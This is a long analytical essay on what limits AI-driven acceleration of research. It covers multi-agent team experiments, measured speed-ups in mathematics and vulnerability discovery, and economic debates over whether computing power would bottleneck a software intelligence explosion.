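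But the same record would appear without any minimum cycle if new ideas became harder to find while research effort grew steadily. Scientific American's *Moore's Law and the Future of Solid-State Electronics* offers another explanation, an experience curve, in which the cost of a single switch falls as cumulative production rises. The curve began before integrated circuits, with mechanical switches and then vacuum tubes. If it explains the trend, the pace depended on how fast production grew.

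Planning may also have contributed. Penn Engineering's *Is Moore's Law Really Dead?* says Moore's rule "both described and inspired" exponential growth. A chipmaker that expects its rivals to double density in two years has good reason to aim for the same date, and less reason to pay to finish much earlier.

The 18-fold rise in research effort is hard to explain if a fixed cycle was the only limit, because companies could have kept the same pace with far fewer researchers. It fits better with Trammell's view that research inputs were usually the scarcer factor. The fastest pace the cycle would allow is still unknown. A minimum cycle might prevent density from doubling every ten weeks even if it never delayed a two-year schedule.

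### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for the same length of time. One candidate is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The results would show at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate work, and how much that size rises with better coordination tools. It is difficult to separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the effect of the problem itself getting harder.

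*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this design at a small scale. Teams of up to eight agents worked on 30 machine-learning competitions, and each agent had its own graphics processor. The scores are average percentile ranks against the human entrants.

| Team | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
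| 4 agents | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 agents | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 agents that share nothing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

A team of eight agents working for three hours slightly outscored one agent working for 24, although the total agent time was the same. With 144 hours of total agent time, the team's lead grew to 7.5 points. Dividing the work among eight agents therefore did not measurably hurt performance. After a day, eight agents were hardly better than four, probably mostly because the competitions were running out of easy improvements. Sharing was essential, since eight agents that worked separately ended up barely ahead of one.

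*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) found that a group of communicating agents solved as many unfamiliar puzzles as a group of independent agents four times its size, and that this advantage grew with the number of agents. Independent agents could still do better when computing power was limited or when there was no clear measure of progress.

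Training can also make AI systems better at teamwork. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to work in organisations of up to nine agents under a deadline. These organisations scored about as well on average as a single agent that produced as much text, in roughly a third of the calculated time. If nine agents are three times as fast as one, Amdahl's law implies that serial steps and coordination take up a quarter of the original time, so even an unlimited number of agents would be at most four times as fast. Two models without this training did worse on 12 of 16 benchmarks when they worked as organisations, so the training seems to have raised this limit.

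The results are less encouraging on tasks closer to Trammell's example. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel helped on three of four tasks, but not on the fourth, which was improving the training of a small language model. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams at building software. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and only one of the four differences in score was statistically significant.

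Agents can duplicate each other's work even when they can read each other's notes. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that independently chose the same next step in a programming task. One then posted a note claiming a direction, but the other duplicated its work again. Assigning roles may help. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles wrote programs for graphics processors that took 1.9 to 27.5 per cent less time to run than those written by agents exploring independently.

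METR (2026) ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun in July, varying the budget rather than the number of agents. The agents outperformed people at small budgets, $3,000 at most, and fell behind at larger ones. METR compares them to apple pickers who can reach only the lower branches. This comparison suggests that doubling the number of equally capable agents would not double the gains, however well they coordinated.

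Trammell also suggests studying the history of the contest. Independent improvements could have come all at once, whereas those that depend on each other probably had to come in sequence. By METR's count (2026), the contest's records made training 31 times as fast, with imported ideas contributing a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and newly invented ones 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the gain came from imported ideas, which researchers might have tried in parallel from the start. However, some of these might not have worked without earlier improvements, and a third of the more recent records needed a new invention.

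Much larger teams have succeeded at mathematics. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents reproducing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Such a proof is easy to divide because agents can prove separate intermediate results and a computer can check each one. According to Zarov and colleagues, OpenAI used around 10,000 agents at once in the group that completed its proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Neither case shows how much longer the work would have taken with a tenth as many agents. The pattern across all these tasks fits *Language model teams as distributed systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026), which found that the structure of the task determines how AI teams scale, much as it does for networks of computers.

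### How AI could shorten the sequence

Amdahl's law treats the length of the serial steps as fixed, but part of that time is thinking. Suppose half of the 20 serial weeks in the 100-week project go to interpreting results and planning the next test. An AI system that thinks 50 times as fast reduces those ten weeks to about a day and a half, and the limit on the overall speedup rises from 5 to 9.8 times. If thinking takes up 90 per cent of the serial time, the limit is 42 times. A more capable system might also choose experiments well enough to finish in five rounds instead of ten, which would halve the wait even if each experiment took as long as before.

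AI systems also have advantages in coordination. A new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, while a new employee needs months of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large, one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. Further gains would then depend on better parallelisation technology. But copies share blind spots, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually train AI researchers to differ from each other more than people do.

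Physical experiments can run in parallel too, given enough equipment. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each AI agent tested its ideas on its own robot and copied successful methods from the others. Adding more agent-robot pairs greatly reduced the time needed to find a reliable way to perform a task. But each trial still took as long as the robot needed to move.

An accurate simulation of the robot factory could remove even that wait, because engineers could test thousands of changes overnight and build only the best. Developing the simulator would take several physical rounds, but later projects could then skip many of them, unless the factory changed so much that the simulator was no longer accurate.

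## Mathematics and software security: acceleration already measured

Mathematics and software security involve few physical steps, so if AI speeds up research anywhere, it should do so there. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR compiled public records of discoveries in software security, mathematics and algorithms and looked for a change in pace around January 2026. It counted discoveries by people as well as by AI because it was mainly interested in the overall rate. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

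### Security flaws found, fixed and exploited

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker misuse a program. Once disclosed, it normally gets an entry in a public catalogue. The table gives METR's counts for four suppliers of widely used software. The last column assumes the 2026 pace continues to the end of the year.

| Software | Disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Annual pace compared with 2025 |
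|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

The US National Vulnerability Database, which covers software in general, added as many entries by early August as in all of 2025, about 1.7 times the 2025 pace.

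AI's share of the rise is harder to determine. AI is credited on 15 of the 36 cURL flaws but on only 26 of Microsoft's 1,927. Many finders may not mention their tools. People may also be spending more to find flaws, with or without AI, because they fear what attackers will find. Anthropic alone has promised up to $100 million in access to one of its models for finding and fixing flaws. METR suggests this spending could be one reason security has sped up more than other fields.

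The number of more serious flaws has generally grown less than the number of minor ones. cURL is an exception. Two of its nine flaws in 2025 were rated above the lowest severity level, compared with 14 of 36 in the first half of 2026.

Attacks have grown much more slowly than disclosures. METR quotes figures from the security company VulnCheck, which counted 45 per cent more disclosed vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 per cent more that attackers were known to have used. The US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities has also grown only slightly faster than before.

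Part of the gap may be a delay, since attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its disclosure. VulnCheck considers it too early to tell whether exploitation will catch up. But attackers may also have little use for more flaws, because a criminal group that already has a reliable way into a company gains little from finding others. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) points out that an attacker needs only one successful path into a system, while defenders have to account for all of them.

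For each new flaw, a developer has to write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it. Microsoft dates its entries by when it fixed and disclosed the flaws, so its engineers have apparently been releasing fixes at about two and a half times the old pace. Writing fixes has therefore not been a hard limit there so far. But Microsoft has also told customers to expect more security updates in each release, which gives them more work. If a hospital's technicians can test and install 100 updates a month and 250 arrive, the backlog grows by 150 a month, and it would grow faster if flaws were found faster. METR's data do not include how long customers take to install updates, so they can't be used to measure how far behind customers have fallen.

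### Counting solved problems

In August, METR considered an acceleration in mathematics likely but hard to measure. Mathematicians posted 743 combinatorics papers to the preprint server arXiv in July, up from 377 in January, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. METR also checked five well-known lists of open problems. AI had helped settle one problem and half of another on a list by the mathematician Ben Green, where the usual rate was just under two problems a year. It had also helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomial equations. METR called this weak evidence.

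The largest list comes from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website, which listed 565 as solved and 652 as open in August, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Between January 2024 and August 2025, before AI contributed much, 111 problems changed from open to solved, or about 67 a year.

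That baseline is unreliable because Bloom records when the website learned of a solution, which can be decades after someone found it. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind used AI to go through 700 problems marked as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. METR tried to reconstruct the true dates and found an increase in 2026, when AI solutions became common, but also one in 2024 that it cannot explain.

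The evidence became much stronger in the autumn. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems after its model had attempted about 4,000. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost of a typical result at very roughly $100 to $1,000. In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

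If at most 31 problems were solved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, the old rate was no more than 0.91 a year. The new rate is 64 a year, which gives a progress multiplier of at least 70. Compared with the best earlier year, the multiplier is 16. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* provides a rough check on the old rate. It found that half of the conjectures in a sample from Wikipedia were still open after about 100 years, which means that about 0.7 of every 100 open conjectures were resolved each year. AI Impacts warns that this sample is probably biased, but the two baselines are close.

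Among the 300 most discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The data therefore do not support the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples because a single one can disprove a general claim.

But a multiplier of 70 is unlikely to last, because mathematicians had built up these problems over many decades and each can be solved only once. The table shows what would happen if AI kept solving 32 per cent of the remaining problems every six months.

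| Half-year | Open at the start | Solved | Pace compared with 1992–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 32 | 70 times |
| Second | 68 | 22 | 48 times |
| Third | 46 | 15 | 32 times |
| Fourth | 31 | 10 | 22 times |

The count falls by more than two-thirds even though AI gets no worse. The problems that stay unsolved longest are probably also the hardest, which would make the pace fall faster. Better AI would keep the pace up for longer. Refilling the list with the next 100 most discussed problems would add ones that mathematicians have discussed less.

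Counts also give all problems equal weight. One of OpenAI's October papers proved that a large region contains none of the zeros that the Riemann hypothesis is about. No one had proved this for any region of that kind, and it would have been among the most important results of the decade if a proof of the whole hypothesis had not made it obsolete six weeks later.

### The Riemann hypothesis, checked in a day

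The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI system, Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how Alpöge posted a four-page note but no paper. The proof itself was 17 million lines of code, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without sleeping.

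The code is in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A Lean proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a fairly simple program, called a kernel, can test each one against the rules of logic. By that evening, Sutherland (2026) had reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors. One independently written checker accepted the full proof in 28 minutes, and another in less than four.

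The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its main library certified the result. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four criteria:

- The formal statement in the library really is the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles correctly.
- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
- Several independent checkers accept the proof.

Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

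Human checking can be far slower. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The argument had to be corrected and grew to more than 500 pages. A computer check was finished only in November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. If people had to check every proof at that pace, checking would become the bottleneck as soon as AI could find proofs quickly. Machine checking removes most of the delay and lets an AI system test its own steps while it searches for a proof.

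Until recently, the difficulty was translating ordinary proofs into code, which took experts years. AI has taken over much of this work too. A group of Anthropic's agents needed 11 days in September to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November they could do it in 30 hours.

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement means what mathematicians intended. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had already vetted the definition in Lean's library. Most problems have no such definition. Of the 57,410 open problems listed on the website Left to Solve, only 1,939 (about 3 per cent) have a statement in Lean.

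OpenAI included a complete Lean proof with 42 per cent of its October results. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. On Christmas morning in 2025, the Cambridge student Kevin Barreto announced that AI had solved one of the Erdős problems. A few hours later, he learned that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977.

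### Understanding and good questions

A computer may accept a proof that nobody understands. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people were posting more and more papers of 100 to 200 pages that AI had written and checked and no human would ever read. The people who certified the Riemann proof said they looked forward to work explaining its ideas, which nobody had yet done. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who held that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. On that view, the multiplier of 70 measures only part of what mathematicians produce.

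Understanding also matters for further progress. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, and Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of another old conjecture. So people can build on an AI system's ideas quickly when they concentrate on one result. But nine leading mathematicians contributed to the paper explaining the model's proof, and doing the same for each of the 372 October results would take more than 3,300 such contributions.

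In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he knows of no direct practical uses for the October results. One of them was a method for computing the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing, in fewer steps than the standard algorithm. The saving is so small that he does not expect anyone to use the method soon. He has no doubt that practical uses would follow if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all the papers, but he adds that people could leave the understanding and the applications to AI. If AI turns out to be good at both, human understanding will stop being a bottleneck for technology, even if mathematicians still value it for its own sake.

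If not, the shortage could get worse, because AI systems increase the need for understanding while weakening people's reasons to acquire it. Noga Alon of Princeton, who had solved dozens of Erdős problems, has stopped trying to solve them now that AI can. Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral researcher, fears in *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that brilliant results will pile up while fewer people have the motivation or ability to follow them.

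Good questions may become scarce as well. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes how someone can now paste a published problem into a chatbot, add a few words of encouragement and wait an hour or two. He calls a list of open problems "a bullseye painted on your field". Mathematicians who want time to work on their own questions may keep them private, which would prevent others from building on them. The software developer Simon Willison has quoted a similar warning that people are using up the supply of fruitful problems "in a non-renewable fashion". How scarce good questions become depends largely on whether AI can pose them as well as answer them, which counts of old problems solved do not measure.

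### Whether other fields will follow

Neither mathematics nor software security depends on laboratory work, and in both it is easy to check whether an attempt has succeeded. Lean accepts a proof or rejects it, and an attack on a test copy of a program works or fails. METR observes that the fields where one number can measure discovery are generally those where results are easy to check, while physicists, chemists and biologists usually judge each other's work qualitatively. The fields where acceleration is easiest to measure are therefore also the ones where AI was likely to help most, so measurements from these fields probably overstate the acceleration elsewhere.

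METR's third group of records shows that progress does not always accelerate, even when results are easy to check. The group covers seven measures of algorithm performance, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish, the speed of a commercial optimisation program and training times in the NanoGPT speedrun. None showed a clear acceleration by August. Stockfish kept improving at about its usual 50 rating points a year. METR found the lack of acceleration surprising because researchers had reported that AI could easily beat the best known results on individual optimisation problems. Companies may be keeping their best improvements secret, and some of the records change only once a year. For language models, each test also requires a training run, which uses scarce computing power.

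The speed-up in mathematics is also a rough test of general formulas for research. In Jones's model, with his usual assumptions, a 70-fold speed-up is possible only if AI takes over at least 82 per cent of the tasks that people used to do, which is plausible for finding and checking proofs. Under the standard idea production function, with λ at 0.75, the same speed-up would require about 290 times as much research effort. Under Trammell's logarithmic version, it would require about 10^40 times as much, which is impossible.

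The logarithmic version therefore looks wrong for mathematics. The mathematics evidence is weaker evidence against it in fields where researchers have to wait for experiments. AI systems have also become more capable, not only more numerous, and the number of solved problems is not the same as the level of technology in the formula.

In other sciences, solving a hard mathematical problem may add little by itself. By September, Anthropic's models had completed an extremely difficult calculation in quantum field theory, the theory that describes elementary particles. A physics blogger featured on Planet Musings calls the calculation a significant accomplishment that surprised the experts, but knows of no fundamental new insight into physics that came from it alone.

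## AI research and chips: limits from computing power

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which requires chips rather than a laboratory. Chips are expensive and slow to make. Computing power could therefore become the bottleneck in AI research, which is supposed to speed up every other field.

### AI that improves AI

In this debate, software means everything that improves an AI system apart from the chips, including training methods, data and the tools that let a model work as an agent. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of a model. Once those copies can do AI research, twice as many of them can look for the next improvement. If this feedback loop keeps speeding up without new chips, the result is called a software intelligence explosion.

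In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that as soon as AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers.

But companies also need chips for experiments and for training new models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. It also quotes OpenAI's report that the share going to its own coding agents rose 100-fold in about six months of 2026. If a company ran a million AI researchers, they would have to share the remaining chips to test their ideas for better training methods.

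### The condition for acceleration

The loop speeds up if each doubling of software efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the one before. This ignores Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel.

Researchers define the return to research as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Progress accelerates if the return is above one. In the idea production function, the return is λ/β.

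Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and about a 50 per cent chance that software alone could sustain an acceleration. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists other published estimates, including 0.83 for chess programs and 1.89 for language models.

The table shows what these returns would mean if the first doubling took six months and researchers never duplicated each other's work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives six months as the recent doubling time for language models.

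| Return | Where the figure comes from | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Low end of Forethought's range | 2.8 times as long | 9,000 years |
| 0.83 | Chess programs | 15% longer | 10 years |
| 1 | Dividing line | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | Forethought's central estimate | 11% less | 3.1 years |
| 1.89 | Language models | 28% less | 1.7 years |
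| 3.6 | High end of Forethought's range | 39% less | 1.3 years |

Ten doublings would make software about 1,000 times as efficient. The estimated time for this runs from 15 months to 9,000 years, which does very little to settle whether it will happen soon. Chan and colleagues calculate that returns of 1.2 to 1.9 would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Under the table's assumptions, this is correct for a return of 1.89, but with a return of 1.2 it would take nearly four years.

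These estimates are also probably too high if the stock of chips is fixed. They compare progress with the growth in research staff, but the staff also had more chips for experiments every year. According to a summary of Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, allowing for this cuts the return to about a third of its estimated value, which is below one. The calculation uses the Cobb-Douglas formula, with a weight of two-thirds for computing and one-third for thinking. With the same chips, doubling the number of researchers then raises research effort by only 26 per cent. The weights are plausible, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models, but the formula's assumption that the elasticity of substitution is one is harder to defend.

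### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure that elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. The more the companies responded by increasing computing per employee, the more easily computing and labor can replace each other.

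However, the result depends on whether research needs computing power in general or experiments close in size to the largest models. Suppose, for example, that computing becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and a company now uses 100 times as much of it per employee and needs 100 times as much to train its largest model.

| Input | Price relative to wages | Amount per employee | Elasticity |
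|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 10 times lower | 100 times higher | 2 |
| Experiments as large as the largest model | 10 times higher | Unchanged | 0 |

Full-size experiments have become ten times as expensive, but the company has not cut back on them at all. This suggests that it can't do without them, even though it looks very flexible when judged by computing.

Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between researchers and computing power, and −0.10 between researchers and experiments. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get extra experiments. If 2.58 is right, an intelligence explosion is possible with a fixed supply of chips. If the elasticity is below one, such an explosion would require that AI progress could accelerate even with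 a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Neither number is very reliable. They come from only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing went to research, so they assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training. The second model is about the number of full-size experiments, which this assumption fixes in advance. The estimate for OpenAI's computing in 2024 implies that research used nine times as much as training. Both results could be wrong if the ratio changed over the decade, though a constant error would not affect them. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest a direct test, in which companies would give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking research managers how much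 faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing or both.

### Whether small experiments are enough

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that computing is a weaker bottleneck than estimates from other industries imply. If thinking and computing matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.7, a typical figure for labour and capital in manufacturing, unlimited thinking could make AI software progress only about six times as fast. The limit rises to 32 times at an elasticity of 0.83 and 1,024 times at 0.91.

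The essay calls any limit below tenfold implausible because many superhuman researchers could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop unpromising ones early. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were less confident. They thought abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, and that computing power for experiments would probably be a bottleneck.

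The past decade provides a better argument. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers could run fewer experiments at close to full size. Progress in algorithms should have slowed if such experiments were essential, but it did not. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero. More efficient software also reduces the compute each small experiment needs, so researchers can run more of them even with a fixed supply of chips.

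But small experiments can miss the improvements that matter most. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithmic changes that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues on a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They attribute a factor of about 2,700 to changes whose benefit depends on model size, and a factor of only 2.6 to changes that help at any size.

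Such a pattern could stall the loop even if AI kept inventing better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A to a million then adds nothing, because the better algorithms need larger training runs to show their worth.

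Forethought's essay estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software could supply the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training computing within a year, without new chips. A computing bottleneck therefore remains a serious possibility. But in the essay's preferred range of elasticities, above 0.83, the bottleneck would have little effect until AI was doing about 100,000 times as much thinking as the human researchers it had replaced.

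### How much each new model has to help

Instead of modelling every input, Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more productive AI research becomes each time AI improves. They measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Their condition follows from two rough figures:

1. A 1 per cent gain in software efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.065 points.
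2. The return to research is about one, because software efficiency and research effort had each been roughly tripling every year.

With a return of one, the loop sustains itself only if each 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to at least 1 per cent more research effort. So a gain of 0.065 points must increase research effort by at least 1 per cent, or about 15 per cent for a whole point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff have estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9 per cent per point, compounded over the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

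The result is less certain than the gap suggests. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate in which software efficiency grows tenfold a year. With the same growth in research effort, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, below the current 9 per cent. But research effort may have grown faster than they assumed, because OpenAI's coding agents now use much more computing, and that would raise the threshold again. The 9 per cent is also an average since early 2025, and they believe each point has become more valuable over time.

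They also describe how an acceleration could begin and then stop. If two parts of training each use half the computing and AI can improve only one of them, training could become at most twice as efficient, even if that part needed no computing at all. This might happen if AI were excellent at speeding up code but poor at finding new model designs.

Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that most other models combine. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck, while if only capability improves, a company must spread the same AI workforce over more tasks. An explosion in AI progress therefore requires the returns on both kinds of progress to be above one, and the lower return determines its speed.

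The central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Tadepalli drew random values for each input from its range of uncertainty, and both returns were above one in 49 per cent of the draws. The ranges reflect only how much published estimates disagree, so this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the draws, and knowing efficiency's true growth rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

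The model includes the chips that run AI researchers but not those needed for experiments or training. Adding an essential input in fixed supply would probably make explosions rarer.

### Better chips and more factories

If a lack of computing power stalls software progress, AI could also help supply more computing power. Forethought describes three feedback loops. The percentages are rough guesses at the chance that each loop could keep accelerating by itself, ignoring obstacles such as regulation.

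| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | About a trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | About a million-fold |
| Chip production | All labour, from mining to running factories | Years to build new factories | 80% | About 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth |

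The loops with longer delays are more likely to keep accelerating. Doubling all the inputs to hardware research has historically led to about five doublings of computing per dollar, far more than the estimates for software. This agrees with Bloom and colleagues' β of 0.2 for chips, since 1/0.2 is 5. Doubling only the thinking would yield less, because hardware research also depends on costly equipment. In chip production, twice as many robots could build roughly twice as many factories and robots, so any improvement in the robots would push the return above one.

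Delays limit how often each loop can repeat. If each new model took three months, the software loop could repeat 40 times in a decade. If a chip factory took three years to build, the production loop could repeat only three times in that decade, however good the designs were.

But AI could shorten the delays. A company that makes training ten times as efficient could train an equally good model in nine days instead of three months, or a much better model in the same three months, but it can't use the whole gain for both. Companies can also improve an existing model with further training, which takes much less time than training a new one, although Chan and colleagues note that no one knows how much this can improve a model. AI might also invent faster ways to build factories, but builders would need time to adopt them.

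A better chip design also helps only gradually, because it doesn't speed up the chips already in data centres. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. If a new design made every chip produced in the next seven months twice as fast, capacity would triple instead of doubling. But that gain would start only after the many months needed to get the design into production.

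Physical limits leave a great deal of room for improvement. For chip technology, Forethought expects about a 100-fold gain from the present kind of chip and a million-fold gain if designs approach the minimum energy for erasing a bit. The trillion-fold figure for software is much less certain. A factor of 100,000 comes from assuming that the first AI to match top human experts will take that many times as much computing to train as a person uses in learning. The remaining factor of ten million is a guess about how far software could improve on the brain.

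Forethought thinks it fairly plausible that a software explosion would slow after a roughly thousand-fold gain and that the chip loops would take over later, at a slower pace. In that case, a computing bottleneck would delay much of the acceleration but not prevent it.

### The pace at Anthropic

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed evidence on how much AI research is already done by AI. *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (Ducellier, 2026) takes the latest figure for code from the company's stock-market filing, which also gives code per engineer. The figures for research and for agents' hours come from Chan and colleagues and from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026).

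| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by Claude | Low single digits (per cent), January 2025 | Over 90%, September 2026 |
| Code per engineer per day | 2024 level | Over 45 times as much, third quarter of 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development led by Claude | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Hours worked by interactive agents for each employee hour | Not reported | 6, August 2026 |

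AI progress did not speed up by anywhere near 45 times over the same period. In September, Chan and colleagues described the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady. METR's public records of algorithms also showed no clear acceleration by August. METR separately measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. According to Tadepalli, that length doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025 and every 131 days from 2023. This is an acceleration, but it began well before Claude led much research, and growth in computing power accounts for about half of the increase in task length.

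These data are too old to show what happened after March 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which was close to the most METR's test could measure without new tasks.

Even so, the figures in the table are compatible with a fairly steady pace. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest as before, the work as a whole would go 1.35 times as fast under Amdahl's law. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the freed staff moved to the remaining tasks, the gain would be about 1.8 times. Neither figure includes time spent waiting for experiments. The 26 per cent is also uncertain, because Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of each task AI had taken over.

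The amount of code written is an even poorer measure of research progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If that figure is comparable with the later one, code per engineer grew more than fivefold in a single quarter, but no one has suggested that AI progress increased by as much.

For now, people seem to limit Anthropic more than chips do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become the bottleneck by June. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Computing power would become the only limit in Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its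 code*.

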